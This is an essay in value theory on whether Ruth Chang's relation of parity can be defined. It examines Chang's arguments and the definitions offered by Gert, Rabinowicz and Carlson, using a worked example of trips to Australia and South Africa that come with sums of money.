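# Can parity be defined? Gert, Rabinowicz and Carlson against Ruth Chang

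## What a definition of parity has to account for

Two things are on a par, in the philosopher Ruth Chang's sense, when they are comparable in value but neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Philosophers and decision theorists have mostly assumed that no such relation exists. Those who take parity seriously disagree about whether it can be defined in more familiar terms. Chang thinks it is basic. Joshua Gert and Wlodek Rabinowicz explain it through the preferences a person may rationally have, and Erik Carlson defines it from "better than" alone. To judge these definitions, we need to know what they have to capture and why anyone believes in parity.

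"Better than", "worse than" and "equally good" are value relations, ways for two items to compare in value. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, asks who was more creative, Mozart or Michelangelo. Mozart comes out ahead in some respects of creativity and Michelangelo in others, and no obvious fact settles who was more creative overall. It makes no sense to call Mozart better than Michelangelo without specifying a respect, such as creativity or chess. Chang calls the respect in which we compare two items the covering consideration. It can be a list of qualities rather than one unified quality. "Goodness as a career", for example, may just consist of the pay, the interest of the work, the colleagues and the time left for a family.

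According to the trichotomy thesis, if two items are comparable, then the first is better than the second, worse than it, or equally good. Anyone who accepts the thesis and finds that none of these three relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo has to conclude that the two are incomparable. Chang thinks this conclusion is premature. It would be true by definition if "incomparable" just meant "neither better, worse nor equally good", but she counts two items as incomparable only when no positive value relation holds between them. A positive value relation, such as "better than" or "at least as good as", is a way in which two items are related, while a negative one, such as "not worse than", is only a way in which they are not. This definition leaves open how many positive relations there are. Someone who recognised only "better" and "worse" would overlook equality and so call equally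 good things incomparable. Chang suggests that believers in the trichotomy have likewise overlooked a relation.

### Two trips

The arguments are easier to check with numbers. Let A(n) be a trip to Australia that comes with n hundred dollars, and S(n) a trip to South Africa that comes with n hundred dollars. Here n is any whole number, and a negative number stands for a surcharge, so that S(-3) costs the traveller $300. The covering consideration is goodness as a holiday, money included. Two rules fix which trips are better than which:

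- Of two trips to the same country, the one with more money is better.
- A trip to one country is better than a trip to the other if and only if it carries at least $300 more.

So A(0) is better than S(-3), and S(3) is better than A(0). The five trips from S(-2) to S(2) are neither better nor worse than A(0). The $300 figure is arbitrary and the sharp cutoff is artificial, which will matter below. The rules settle every question about which trip is better, but by design they leave open whether A(0) and S(0) are on a par or incomparable.

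### The small-improvement argument

Neither A(0) nor S(0) is better than the other, and they are not equally good either. A(1) is better than A(0), since it is the same trip with $100 more. Whatever is better than one of two equally good things is better than the other, so if A(0) and S(0) were equally good, A(1) would also be better than S(0). But A(1) would need another $200 to be better than S(0). So none of the three familiar relations holds between A(0) and S(0).

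This is the small-improvement argument, which began as an argument about preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* finds a hint of it in Leonard Savage's work from 1954 and a full version in 1958 by R. Duncan Luce, who credited Howard Raiffa. The best-known version about value is Joseph Raz's, in which a slightly improved career as a lawyer is still not better than a career as a clarinettist.

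The rules make the premises true for the trips, but somebody has to defend them for real careers. The obvious objection is that one career may be better, or the two may be exactly equal, and we can't tell. Donald Regan pressed this objection against Raz. It has some force, since the argument works best on very different items, which are the ones we are worst at comparing.

Chang answers with a case that leaves no room for ignorance. You taste a sharp, full-bodied coffee and a soothing, fragrant jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant jasmine would taste better than the first jasmine, but still not better than the coffee. You have authority on how these drinks taste to you, and it is hard to see what hidden fact could make you wrong. If the drinks are comparable, this looks like a good counterexample to the trichotomy thesis. A sceptic could accept it, though,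 and still blame ignorance in the cases of careers and artists, where nobody has that sort of authority.

For those cases, Chang imagines an appointments committee comparing two philosophers, Aye and Bea, on the talent they have shown in their work to date. The members read everything, argue at length, consult outside opinion, and conclude that neither has shown more. Their evidence supports that verdict, so they are not just reporting that they don't know. Anyone who insists that they simply don't know has to hold that such verdicts are systematically mistaken, and explain why. This argument is weaker than the one from the coffee case, since careful committees can share a mistake.

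Chang also has a version of the argument that doesn't depend on any particular verdict. It compares two very different careers as the salary in one rises, dollar by dollar, until that career goes from clearly worse than the other to clearly better. Plausibly, no single dollar takes it from worse to better, so at some salary it must be neither. If the two careers were equally good at that salary, fifty cents more would make the first one better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a single dollar would take it from worse to better after all.

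### The chaining argument

Someone who believes in incomparability can accept everything so far. To establish parity, Chang also needs to show that some items are comparable even though none of the three relations holds between them.

Chang imagines a sculptor slightly worse than Michelangelo in one respect of creativity, then another slightly worse again, and so on down to Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor. Mozart is clearly comparable with Talentlessi, because he is more creative. She then works back up the chain using the principle that, between two very different items, a small change in a single respect cannot turn comparability into incomparability. So Mozart is also comparable with the slightly better sculptor next in line, and so on up to Michelangelo. With the trips, S(-3) is comparable with A(0), because it is worse. S(-2) differs from S(-3) by only $100, so it is comparable with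 A(0) too, and two more steps lead to S(0). But neither A(0) nor S(0) is better than the other, and they are not equally good, so if they are comparable, a fourth relation holds between them.

The contentious step is from S(-3) to S(-2), where "worse than" stops applying. Carlson needs a strengthened chaining argument for his own purposes, but in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness* (2007) he grants that a committed believer in the trichotomy will refuse to take such a step.

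Chang herself restricts the principle. Suppose that nobody can weigh one person's well-being against another's, and that one state of affairs is better than another only if someone is better off in it and no one is worse off. If a pair of numbers represents the well-being of two people, then (10, 9) and (9, 10) are incomparable, but raising the 9 in the second pair by one gives (10, 10), which is better than (10, 9). A tiny change in one respect has made incomparable states comparable. Chang therefore applies the principle only where one respect can make up for another. The trips seem to qualify, as enough money makes up for any difference in destination. She also requires that the small changes introduce no new value. Raising a lawyer's salary from $82,000 to $515,600 may introduce one by making the lawyer a member of the upper class, but a $300 surcharge on a holiday hardly will.

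A more serious problem is that the chaining argument has the same shape as a sorites, a fallacy that depends on a vague word. For example, a person with one pound is not rich, and one more pound never makes someone rich who was not rich before, so a person with a million pounds is not rich. Chang noticed this, and points out that sound arguments can have the same shape. For example, zero is a natural number, and if n is a natural number, so is n + 1. The chaining argument is fallacious in this way only if "comparable" is vague, and "comparable" does not seem to come in degrees as "rich" and "bald" do. She is not sure that this is decisive, so she argues directly that cases like Mozart and Michelangelo are not borderline.

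Her argument compares two cases in which someone has to decide. In the first, Herbert is borderline bald, and Jack, who knows all about Herbert's hair, must put him on either the "bald" pile or the "not bald" pile. Jack may as well flip a coin, and if Jill puts Herbert on the other pile, she and Jack don't really disagree. In the second, Jack flips a coin to decide whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, but this doesn't settle the question. If Jill decides differently, they do disagree, and each can give the other reasons.

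In the later and fuller *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang calls what is left over after such a decree "resolutional remainder". She denies that it comes from anxiety about high stakes, since a teacher who decrees that Timmy's finger painting is more beautiful than Tommy's leaves the question as open as it was, though little depends on the answer. Chang acknowledges that most philosophers writing on these cases favour vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records one attraction of that view, which is that everybody needs vagueness anyway and nobody otherwise needs a fourth relation. A defender of vagueness could also reply that evaluative words have a special sort of vagueness, which decrees can't remove. Chang answers that this would be a new phenomenon and that its defenders have to explain it. That is fair, but parity is a new phenomenon too, so she has to explain it as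 well.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that Chang's reply misses its target even if everything in it is correct. Her arguments work against people who think that Mozart and Michelangelo are a borderline case of "more creative". But a believer in incomparability can say that S(0) is definitely incomparable with A(0), and that only the edge of the incomparable zone is blurred, somewhere around S(-3) and S(-2). Similarly, plenty of people are definitely rich even though no particular pound made them rich. If this view were true, Chang's principle about small differences would be false but would still seem compelling, for the same reason that "one pound can't make you rich" does.

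If the edge is sharp, as the $300 rule makes it, the argument is not a fallacy, but its principle directly contradicts the view it is supposed to refute. To an opponent who thinks comparability ends between S(-3) and S(-2), the principle amounts to an assertion that it can't end there, and the rest of the chain adds no support for that assertion.

Elson does not conclude that parity is unreal, or even that the chaining argument is certainly a sorites, since showing that it is one would require independent knowledge that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable. Still, Elson seems right that the chain gives someone who already believes in incomparability no reason to give up that belief. So the existence of parity remains in dispute, and the search for a definition is best understood as conditional, as Carlson presents his own attempt: if there is a relation of roughly the kind Chang describes,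 what is it?

### A difference that favours neither side

Chang argues for parity by elimination, which shows only what parity is not. She had sketched a more positive account, based on the evaluative difference between two items, in her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection on incommensurability. A difference is nonzero if it has some extent, and biased if it favours one of the items. When one item is better, the difference is nonzero and biased. When the two are equally good, it is zero and so unbiased. When they are on a par, Chang proposes, it is nonzero and unbiased. Incomparable items have no evaluative difference at all, not even a difference of zero.

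She explains this by analogy with distance. London and Glasgow are 345 air miles apart, not 345 *northerly* air miles, so the distance favours neither city. She also adapts a diamond-shaped diagram by Adam Morton, with one item at the top, one at the bottom, and one at each side. Height represents betterness, so the top item is better than both side items and the bottom item is worse than both. Morton left the side items unconnected because he was modelling incomparability. Chang connects them with a horizontal line whose length represents the size of their unbiased difference.

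Carlson objects that the comparison with distance fails. Goodness, length and price are properties that an item has to some degree, and one item can have more of them than another. But Glasgow can't have more distance than London, and there is no such comparative as "distancier". For a proper parallel with value, the distance would have to reflect some property that each city has to a degree, such as how far north it lies. But then the difference is biased, since it favours Glasgow.

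Carlson considers a possible reply on Chang's behalf, that items on a par differ in the *quality* of their value and not in its quantity. But if "better", "worse" and "equally good" apply only to things whose value has the same quality, a difference in quality seems to make things incomparable rather than on a par.

The objection seems sound, and the diamond doesn't answer it. Only the horizontal line in the diagram separates parity from incomparability, and the question was what justifies drawing that line. The trips example has the same problem. Chang allows unbiased differences to be larger or smaller, but nothing about the money or the destinations settles whether the unbiased difference between A(0) and S(2) is larger than the one between A(0) and S(0).

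### What primitivism claims

A weak illustration need not be a problem for someone who thinks that parity has no deeper explanation. Chang (2016), in *Parity*, describes it as a fourth, basic and sui generis value relation. On this view, her primitivism, neither other value relations nor preferences explain what parity is. Her most useful discussion of what a definition could achieve is a reply to Gert, who had proposed to understand the hard cases in terms of what it would be a mistake to choose.

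Chang (2005) argues in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* that a definition can pick out exactly the right cases without explaining what the thing is. If we defined red as "not blue, not green, not orange" and so on through all the other colours, the definition would fit all and only red things, but being red does not consist in failing to be the other colours. Similarly, "comparable, but neither better, nor worse, nor equally good" fits every case of parity but reveals nothing about its nature. We could also define "better than" as "not worse, not equally good and not on a par", but nobody would infer from this that betterness is second-rate.

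Gert hoped to explain the hard cases through a single deeper notion that also explains the usual three relations, and so avoid adding a fourth. Chang replies that we can define every colour by the wavelength of light, and this doesn't make red any less a colour than blue. Likewise, if an analysis derives parity and betterness in the same way, parity is still on a level with the other three relations.

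This reply seems correct, but it defends a weaker claim than primitivism. It establishes that parity belongs beside the other three relations, but someone could accept this and still hold a reductive account, which explains parity, and perhaps all four relations, in other terms.

To argue against accounts that start from choice, Chang needs the further claim that how two items compare is a separate matter from how a person should respond to them in choosing. She allows that there may be important connections between the two, but thinks these have to be established by substantive argument and don't follow from the meaning of "better". She says she can't defend this view in the paper, but she offers a test case. Some philosophers are satisficers, who think it is sometimes no mistake to pass up the best option for one that is good enough. If "better" meant "to be chosen, on pain of having made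 a mistake", satisficers would be contradicting themselves. Chang does not agree with them, but she doubts that a definition can refute them. This is a problem for Gert's wording in particular, because an account that starts from preference could let a satisficer prefer the best option and blamelessly choose another.

### Five tests

These arguments yield five tests for any definition of parity.

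1. It must make parity symmetric, irreflexive and nontransitive. If A(0) is on a par with S(0), then S(0) is on a par with A(0). Nothing is on a par with itself, because everything is exactly as good as itself. Parity therefore can't be transitive, or else A(0), being on a par with S(0), which is on a par with A(0), would be on a par with itself. Nor does parity always fail to carry over. Three different things can all be on a par with one another, though to see this in the example we need a third destination, say Norway, under the same $300 rule. Carlson reports that Chang confirmed to him that she understands the relation in this way.

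2. It must allow small improvements. A(1) is better than A(0), and a definition that puts A(0) on a par with S(0) should put A(1) on a par with S(0) too. Chang asks for slightly more, namely that either of two items on a par could be improved a little without becoming the better one. The example meets this condition for A(0) and S(0). It does not for A(0) and S(2), but only because the money comes in steps of $100 and the next step up from S(2) is S(3).

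3. It must separate parity from incomparability. Chang complains that Gert's definitions fail here. When two options are incomparable it is also no mistake to choose either, and this may remain so after one of them improves. The difficulty is general, since "neither better, nor worse, nor equally good" is true of incomparable things as well.

4. It must avoid circularity. "Comparable, but neither better, nor worse, nor equally good" does shut out incomparable things, but it uses the word "comparable". Two items are comparable when some positive value relation holds between them, and parity is supposed to be one of those relations. Whoever defines parity in this way has to explain comparability without relying on parity.

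5. It must say what parity consists in, as the definition of red by the other colours fails to do for red. This is the hardest test to apply, because people who agree on every case may still disagree about which of two matching descriptions explains the other. A definition could pass the other four tests and fail this one, and then Chang could accept it as true and remain a primitivist.

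## Defining parity by the preferences one may have: Gert and Rabinowicz

Gert and Rabinowicz both build on the fitting-attitudes analysis of value, according to which to be valuable is to be something one ought to favour. Franz Brentano held a version of it in 1889, and A. C. Ewing and Thomas Scanlon are among its later defenders. The kind of favouring depends on the kind of value, since one ought to admire what is admirable and desire what is desirable. For betterness, the favouring is preference, so A(1) is better than A(0) if and only if someone who knows what the two trips are like ought to prefer A(1) to A(0) as a holiday.

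If a billionaire will reward you for preferring A(0), perhaps you ought to prefer it, but that doesn't make it the better trip. So only reasons that come from the trips themselves can count, though it is hard to say exactly which reasons those are. Preferring a trip also can't consist in judging it better, because the analysis would then explain betterness in terms of itself. Gert avoids this circle by taking a preference to be a disposition to choose.

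In *Value and Parity* (2004), Gert adds a distinction between preferences that rationality requires and preferences that it merely permits. According to Rabinowicz's *Value Relations* (2008), this was Gert's main contribution, since earlier defenders of the analysis seem to have worked with requirements alone. Gert's starting point is that people rarely regard their own preferences as the only rational ones. Two travellers who know the same facts and apply the same standards may have different preferences, one for A(0) and the other for S(0), without either making a mistake. If rationality requires us to prefer x to y, then x is better. If it requires us to be indifferent, they are equally good. If it permits us to prefer x and permits us to prefer y, they seem to be on a par.

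Gert thought that this would make parity too large a category, so his own definition adds a condition. For every third item z, whatever preferences one may or must have between z and x, one may or must also have between z and y. But rationality requires us to prefer A(1) to A(0) and doesn't require us to prefer it to S(0), so under this condition A(0) and S(0) are not on a par. Rabinowicz rejects the condition for this reason, and he is clearly right to, since cases in which a small improvement makes no difference are the ones that led Chang to parity.

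If preferences are dispositions to choose, Chang's satisficer becomes a problem again, because we can no longer describe him as preferring the best option and choosing another. Rabinowicz answers with an example of Michael Slote's, in which a hotel manager gives an impoverished family an ordinary room although the presidential suite is vacant. Rabinowicz thinks two covering considerations apply here. The suite is better as accommodation, but the ordinary room may be equally good as shelter, which is what the family came for. This handles the hotel case well enough, but it doesn't help with a satisficer who sticks to a single covering consideration and still sees no need to prefer the best. Rabinowicz himself calls his remarks on satisficing sketchy.

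### Ranges of preference strength

Gert models his idea by supposing we can measure how strongly someone prefers an item. He gives each item a range, from the weakest strength of preference that rationality permits to the strongest. Suppose the range is 10 to 40 for x and 5 to 30 for y. You may then prefer x with strength 30 and y with strength 10, or x with strength 10 and y with strength 30, or both with strength 20. So you may prefer either one or be indifferent. According to Gert's Range Rule, x is better than y if and only if x's minimum exceeds y's maximum.

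This model can handle a single improvement. Let A(0) have the range 10 to 20, A(1) the range 21 to 30, and S(0) the range 10 to 30. Then A(1) is better than A(0), and neither is better or worse than S(0). But Rabinowicz shows that the model fails once we improve the other trip as well. For our example, the proof goes as follows.

1. A(1) is better than A(0), so the minimum for A(1) exceeds the maximum for A(0).
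2. S(1) is better than S(0), so the minimum for S(1) exceeds the maximum for S(0).
3. Suppose that the maximum for A(0) is at least as high as the maximum for S(0). Then, by step 1, the minimum for A(1) exceeds the maximum for S(0), and A(1) is better than S(0).
4. Suppose instead that the maximum for S(0) is the higher one. Then, by step 2, the minimum for S(1) exceeds the maximum for A(0), and S(1) is better than A(0).

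One of these suppositions must be true, but both conclusions are false under the $300 rule. So no ranges fit A(0), A(1), S(0) and S(1).

The Range Rule requires too large an effect from an extra $100, since even the weakest permissible preference for A(1) must be stronger than the strongest permissible preference for A(0). The money would more naturally shift the range a little, say from 10–30 to 11–31. But Gert allows people to combine any permissible strengths, and ranges for single items can't rule out combining a preference of strength 30 for A(0) with one of strength 11 for A(1). Rationality would then permit you to prefer the same trip without the money.

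One could try to keep the ranges and change the rule. Chang proves that, on some plausible assumptions, only the Pareto Interval Rule allows parity. She assumes, among other things, that an item is better if its whole range lies above the other's, that only items with identical ranges are equally good, and that one can improve either of two items on a par without making it the better one. She leaves incomparability aside. Under the Pareto Interval Rule, x is better than y if both ends of x's range are at least as high as the corresponding ends of y's and the ranges are not identical. Two items are on a par when one range lies strictly inside the other.

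This rule can handle our two countries. Let S(n) have the single value n, and let A(n) have the range from n - 3 to n + 3. S(0) and S(2) both lie strictly inside A(0)'s range, which runs from -3 to 3. S(3) is at the top of that range, so it is better than A(0), as it should be.

Chang nevertheless thinks the rule is probably wrong. Suppose apple juice, orange juice and pineapple juice are on a par in tastiness. A mixture of apple and orange could be better than either of those juices alone without being better than pineapple, and the same could be true of the other two mixtures. The rule forbids this. Under it, the ranges of three items on a par lie one inside the next, so anything better than the items with the widest and narrowest ranges must also be better than the one in between.

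The trips to Norway, N(n), let us get the same result without relying on anyone's taste in juice. The ranges of A(0), S(0) and N(0) would have to lie one inside the next. Suppose Australia's is the widest and Norway's the narrowest (the argument is the same for any other order). Neither A(-2) nor S(0) is better than the other, so one of their ranges lies inside the other. A(-2)'s can't be the inner one, because S(0)'s range lies inside A(0)'s, and A(-2) would then be on a par with A(0) instead of worse. So S(0)'s range lies inside A(-2)'s. For similar reasons, N(2)'s range lies inside S(0)'s, and so inside A(-2)'s, which puts N(2) and A(-2) on a par. But N(2) carries $400 more and is therefore better.

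The underlying problem is that a range has only two ends. Comparing ranges by their ends amounts to checking whether two rankings agree, and Rabinowicz cites a theorem that some betterness relations need more than two rankings to represent them.

In 2015 Gert accepted that his original model had serious formal problems and offered an improved interval model. He derives it from an account on which what is rational depends on people's responses, and thinks this helps explain why we have a concept that Rabinowicz's model fits. Gert now sees his view, Chang's and Rabinowicz's as reinforcing one another. Chang may find this harder to accept because she is a primitivist.

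### Permissible orderings

Rabinowicz keeps Gert's two levels, requirement and permission, but applies them to whole preference orderings. Let K be the class of all permissible preference orderings of the items we want to compare. K contains at least one ordering, and in each ordering preference and indifference are transitive. An ordering may also contain preferential gaps, where it neither ranks one item above the other nor ranks them level. Then:

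- x is better than y if and only if every ordering in K ranks x above y.
- x and y are equally good if and only if every ordering in K ranks them level.
- x and y are on a par if and only if some ordering in K ranks x above y and another ranks y above x.
- x and y are incomparable if and only if every ordering in K has a gap between them.

Someone who is indifferent between two trips has weighed them, found the reasons equal, and can happily take either, whereas someone with a gap in her preferences sees reasons on both sides and hasn't resolved the conflict. She will still choose if she has to, but Rabinowicz counts only dispositions to make reasoned choices as preferences, so that her choice doesn't automatically reveal one. He also doesn't call two items incomparable just because a gap is permissible, just as we don't call something undesirable because it is all right not to desire it.

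For the trips, let each ordering in K add a bonus of t dollars to every trip to Australia, so that it ranks A(n) by 100n + t and S(n) by 100n. K contains one such ordering for every t strictly between -300 and 300.

The bonus makes no difference between two trips to the same country, so every ordering ranks the one with more money higher. An ordering ranks A(m) above S(n) if and only if 100m + t is greater than 100n. This holds for every permitted t if and only if A(m) comes with at least $300 more. If A(m) comes with only $200 more, a traveller with t = -250 will prefer South Africa. Likewise, every ordering ranks S(n) above A(m) if and only if S(n) comes with at least $300 more. These are exactly the betterness relations that we stipulated.

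With t = 100 a traveller prefers A(0) to S(0), and with t = -100 she prefers S(0), so the two are on a par. A(1) and S(0) are on a par too, since t = -200 still puts South Africa ahead. But nobody may prefer A(0) to A(1), because each ordering applies the same t to both. This was the restriction on combinations that Gert's model couldn't express. Adding Norway is no problem either, as it just needs a bonus of its own. (The three bonuses, counting South Africa's as zero, must then all lie less than $300 apart.)

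The definition passes the first four of the five tests. Parity is symmetric, nothing is on a par with itself because no ordering ranks an item above itself, and A(0), S(0) and A(1) show that parity isn't transitive. One of two items on a par can be slightly improved and still be on a par with the other. Parity differs from incomparability, and the definition doesn't use the word "comparable".

Whether two items are on a par depends on what we put into K. Suppose that K contained only one ordering, which ranked one trip above another when it was better and had a gap everywhere else. The betterness relations would be the same, but A(0) and S(0) would be incomparable. Rabinowicz concludes that we can't determine from betterness alone which items are on a par, though he notes that Carlson, who doesn't analyse value through preference, disagrees.

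This also makes the fifth test difficult. We chose the limits on t to fit the $300 rule, so K can't explain why the rule holds. A defender of the fitting-attitudes analysis will say that the features of the trips, such as the scenery and the money, justify certain preferences, and that the value relations consist in those preferences being justified. Chang could accept every ordering in K and say that we may prefer either trip *because* they are on a par. The model fits both accounts, so whether it shows what parity consists in depends on whether the fitting-attitudes analysis is right.

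On Rabinowicz's account, if the orderings in K disagree about A(0) and S(0), it is false that A(0) is better than S(0), because one item is better than another only if every ordering ranks it higher. This distinguishes the account from a theory of vagueness, on which each ordering would be one way of making "better" precise and the claim would be neither true nor false. Chang herself has proposed a similar model, but with a class of legitimate *evaluations* instead of permissible preferences. Rabinowicz objects that if two items are on a par, an evaluation that ranks one above the other is incorrect, and asks how it can then be legitimate. Opposing preferences don't raise this difficulty, since neither has to be correct at the expense of the other.

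The model allows for 15 relations between two items. There are four possible attitudes to a pair (preferring the first, preferring the second, indifference and a gap), each of which is either permissible or not, and at least one must be permissible, which gives 2⁴ - 1 = 15. Parity covers the four relations in which both preferences are permissible, since indifference and a gap may each be permissible or not. Some of the fifteen may have no real instances. Perhaps, for example, whenever we may prefer either of two things we may also be indifferent between them, though Rabinowicz reports that David Braddon-Mitchell suggested analytic and continental philosophy as a counterexample.

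Two items can also be on a par when most permissible orderings rank one of them higher. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, measure how far the permissible orderings agree about two items. If we spread the orderings evenly over the range of t, half of them rank A(0) above S(0), two thirds rank A(1) above it, five sixths A(2), and all of them A(3). So the sharp cutoff at $300 is the end of a gradual change. This may be why the step from S(-3) to S(-2) in the chaining argument seems innocent, since only a sixth of the orderings change. But someone who believes in incomparability could say that those orderings acquire a gap instead of a reversed preference.

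### Preferring what is not better

Suppose that a traveller judges A(0) and S(0) to be on a par but prefers A(0). If a preference is a disposition to make a reasoned choice, she seems to regard the reasons for Australia as stronger, so it is unclear how she can deny that Australia is better. Rabinowicz (2011), in a second paper titled *Value Relations*, credits this objection to Andrew Reisner and Sarah Stroud and gives two replies.

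One is that the weights we give to different respects are partly optional. The traveller has settled on t = 100, which makes the reasons for Australia stronger. But she knows that t = -100 would have been just as justifiable, so she can deny that Australia is better. This does seem consistent, but a critic could still ask what reason she has for adopting t = 100. If she has none, it is less clear that her preference rests on the balance of reasons rather than on an arbitrary decision about how to balance them.

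The other reply redefines preference. The 2011 paper and the later *Value Relations Revisited* (Rabinowicz 2012) define preferring x to y as favouring x more than one favours y. Favouring is an attitude to a single item, such as admiring it or liking it. The traveller may be very keen on the Australian trip and somewhat less keen on the South African one without having compared them, so her preference involves no verdict that could contradict the denial that the Australian trip is better. This definition also allows preferences between things that nobody can literally choose between, such as Mozart and Michelangelo.

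The change has two further effects. First, the transitivity of betterness now follows from the meaning of "greater degree". The original model derived it from a requirement of rationality on choices, although many philosophers regard it as true by the meaning of "better". Second, incomparability becomes less rare. It is hard to find two things between which rationality forbids a reasoned choice, but Rabinowicz thinks that we admire Isaac Newton and Mother Teresa in such different ways that neither degree of admiration need be greater than the other, nor need the two be the same. This is plausible, but it explains the incomparability of values by an incomparability of attitudes, which may be just as puzzling.

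*Value and Preference Relations* (Rossi 2015) discusses a different objection, raised by Johan Gustafsson, who holds that every value relation should have a corresponding preference relation. Preference corresponds to betterness, indifference to equality and a preferential gap to incomparability, but Rabinowicz's account has no attitude that corresponds to parity. Rabinowicz could reasonably answer that he doesn't need one. He defines parity by which of the ordinary attitudes are permissible, and a permission to have either of two attitudes is not a further attitude.

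In *The Fitting-Attitude Analysis of Value Relations*, Mauro Rossi (2017) returns to the traveller's problem and argues that none of Rabinowicz's replies succeeds if strict preferences involve judgements of betterness. On Rossi's alternative, two items are on a par when the opposite preferences are only *relatively* permissible, not permissible without qualification. The proposal relies on the difference between a sufficient reason for a preference, which is enough to justify it, and a decisive reason, which rules out the alternatives. Rossi uses it to derive more value relations than Rabinowicz's fifteen.

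The disagreement depends on what a strict preference is. If strictly preferring one item involves judging it to be better, Rabinowicz has a worse problem than the traveller's apparent inconsistency, because his explanation of betterness through preference would be circular. Rossi's amendment might still save the definition of parity, but parity would then be explained partly through betterness, which would itself still need an explanation.

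## Defining parity by betterness alone: Carlson

Carlson tries to define parity in terms of "better than", without using preferences. He assumes that "better than" is transitive and that no two things are each better than the other. His definition is meant to pick out the pairs on a par by their relations to other things. He takes no stand on whether any such pairs exist, but if his definition works, anyone who understands "better than" already has all they need to understand parity.

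Carlson first gave the definition in the 2007 paper and published an article on it, *Parity Demystified*, in 2010. In the article he speaks of defining parity by the standard value relations, so he can use "equally good" as well as "better than". This makes little difference, because we can arguably define "equally good" by "better than", counting two items as equally good if exactly the same things are better than each and exactly the same things are worse.

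### Almost better

A(2) is not better than S(0), since it would need another $100. But it only just falls short, because any trip that is better than A(2) is better than S(0) too. Carlson's auxiliary relation, "almost better than", captures this. Write x ≻ y for "x is better than y" and x ⋟ y for "x is almost better than y". Then x ⋟ y if and only if x is not better than y and at least one of these conditions holds:

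- (i) for all z, if z ≻ x, then z ≻ y
- (ii) for all z, if y ≻ z, then x ≻ z

The trips better than A(2) are those to Australia with at least $300 and those to South Africa with at least $500. All of them are better than S(0), so A(2) ⋟ S(0). But A(1) ⋟ S(0) does not hold. Condition (i) fails because A(2) is better than A(1) but not better than S(0), and condition (ii) fails because S(-1) is worse than S(0) but not worse than A(1).

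Carlson admits that the name "almost better" is slightly misleading, because equally good things also count as almost better than each other. Hájek and Rabinowicz use the same words for a different relation, which holds when nearly all permissible preference orderings rank one item above the other. If the money came in single dollars, a trip to Australia with $298 could count as almost better than S(0) on their definition, but only the trip with $299 would on Carlson's.

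Two items are on a par, on Carlson's definition, when neither is better and some third item is better than one of them but only almost better than the other. The third item may also lie below them. In symbols, x ∼ y if and only if neither x ≻ y nor y ≻ x, and there is a z for which one of these holds:

- z ≻ x and z ⋟ y
- z ≻ y and z ⋟ x
- x ≻ z and y ⋟ z
- y ≻ z and x ⋟ z

A(2) is better than A(0) and almost better than S(0), so A(0) and S(0) are on a par. A(1) and S(0) are on a par for the same reason, so the definition lets two items remain on a par after a small improvement to one of them. Parity so defined is symmetric, because swapping x and y only changes the order of the four conditions. Nothing is on a par with itself, because some z would then have to be both better and almost better than x, or x both better and almost better than z, and the definition of "almost better" excludes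 both. Parity isn't transitive, because A(0) is on a par with S(0), and S(0) with A(1), but A(1) is better than A(0). Sometimes, though, three items are all on a par with one another, as A(0), S(0) and N(0) are.

Under this definition, two items can fail to be on a par even though neither is better and they are not equally good. An example is Chang's pair of incomparable states (10, 9) and (9, 10), where the numbers stand for two people's well-being. Suppose well-being comes in whole numbers with no upper or lower limit. The states better than (10, 9) but not better than (9, 10) are (11, 9), (12, 9) and so on. Each has a better one after it that still isn't better than (9, 10), so (i) fails for all of them. Condition (ii) also fails, because (8, 10) is worse than (9, 10) but not worse than any of these states. The other three ways of being on a par fail similarly, so the two states are not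 on a par, as Chang would want.

But this result depends on well-being having no upper limit. If nobody's well-being can exceed 100, the series ends with (100, 9). Any state better than that gives the second person at least 10 and is therefore better than (9, 10). So (100, 9) is almost better than (9, 10), and the definition puts the two original states on a par. It is hard to see why a ceiling far above either person's well-being in those states should make the states comparable.

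### The six premises

To show that his definition picks out the right pairs, Carlson uses six premises. In plain words:

1. If two items are on a par, neither is better and they are not equally good.
2. If exactly the same things are better than x as are better than y, and exactly the same things are worse, then x and y are not on a par.
3. If two items are on a par, then something is better than everything that is better than just one of them, or something is worse than everything that is worse than just one of them.
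4. Between a better item and a worse one, every chain of successively worse items is finite.
5. If two items satisfy the definition, they are comparable.
6. If two items are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good, then they are on a par.

The first four premises establish that all items on a par satisfy the definition. Suppose that A(0) and S(0) are on a par. By premise 1, neither is better. By premise 2, something is better or worse than just one of them. A(1) is an example, since it is better than A(0) but not S(0). If A(1) isn't almost better than S(0), then something better than A(1) still isn't better than S(0), and A(2) is such an item. We could keep moving to better items in this way, but premise 3 sets an upper limit. A(5), for instance, is better than A(1), A(2), S(1) and S(2), which are all the trips that are better than just one of the pair. Premise 4 then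 guarantees that we stop after finitely many steps. Here we stop at A(2), which satisfies the definition because it is better than A(0) and almost better than S(0). If nothing had been better than just one of the pair, a similar argument would have used something worse than just one.

Carlson supports premise 3 with Chang's idea that things on a par must be somewhat similar in value, so something *much* better than one of them should be better than the other too. This seems reasonable. It also explains why the states (10, 9) and (9, 10) don't count as on a par when well-being has no limit, because we can then improve the first person's lot in (10, 9) forever without reaching a state better than (9, 10).

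Premise 4 matters because, if money could be divided without limit, no trip to Australia would *only just* fall short of being better than S(0). However close a trip came to $300, another would come closer. No two trips would then be on a par by the definition, although nothing important about them had changed. Carlson proposes sorting such items into bands, as narrow as we like, and applying the definition to the bands. Here it would be enough to treat all amounts within the same cent as one.

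Carlson needs the last two premises to prove the converse, that all items satisfying the definition are on a par. Suppose that A(0) and S(0) satisfy the definition. Then neither is better than the other. They aren't equally good either, since if they were, A(2) would be better than S(0), not just almost better. They are comparable by premise 5, and therefore on a par by premise 6.

The argument for premise 5 is a version of Chang's chaining argument, running from A(3), a trip better than S(0), down to A(0). To support the contentious first step, from A(3) to A(2), Carlson adds that a minimal improvement to A(2) in any respect, not just one, would make it better than S(0). This is supposed to make it more plausible that A(2) and S(0) are already comparable.

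I doubt that this would move an opponent.

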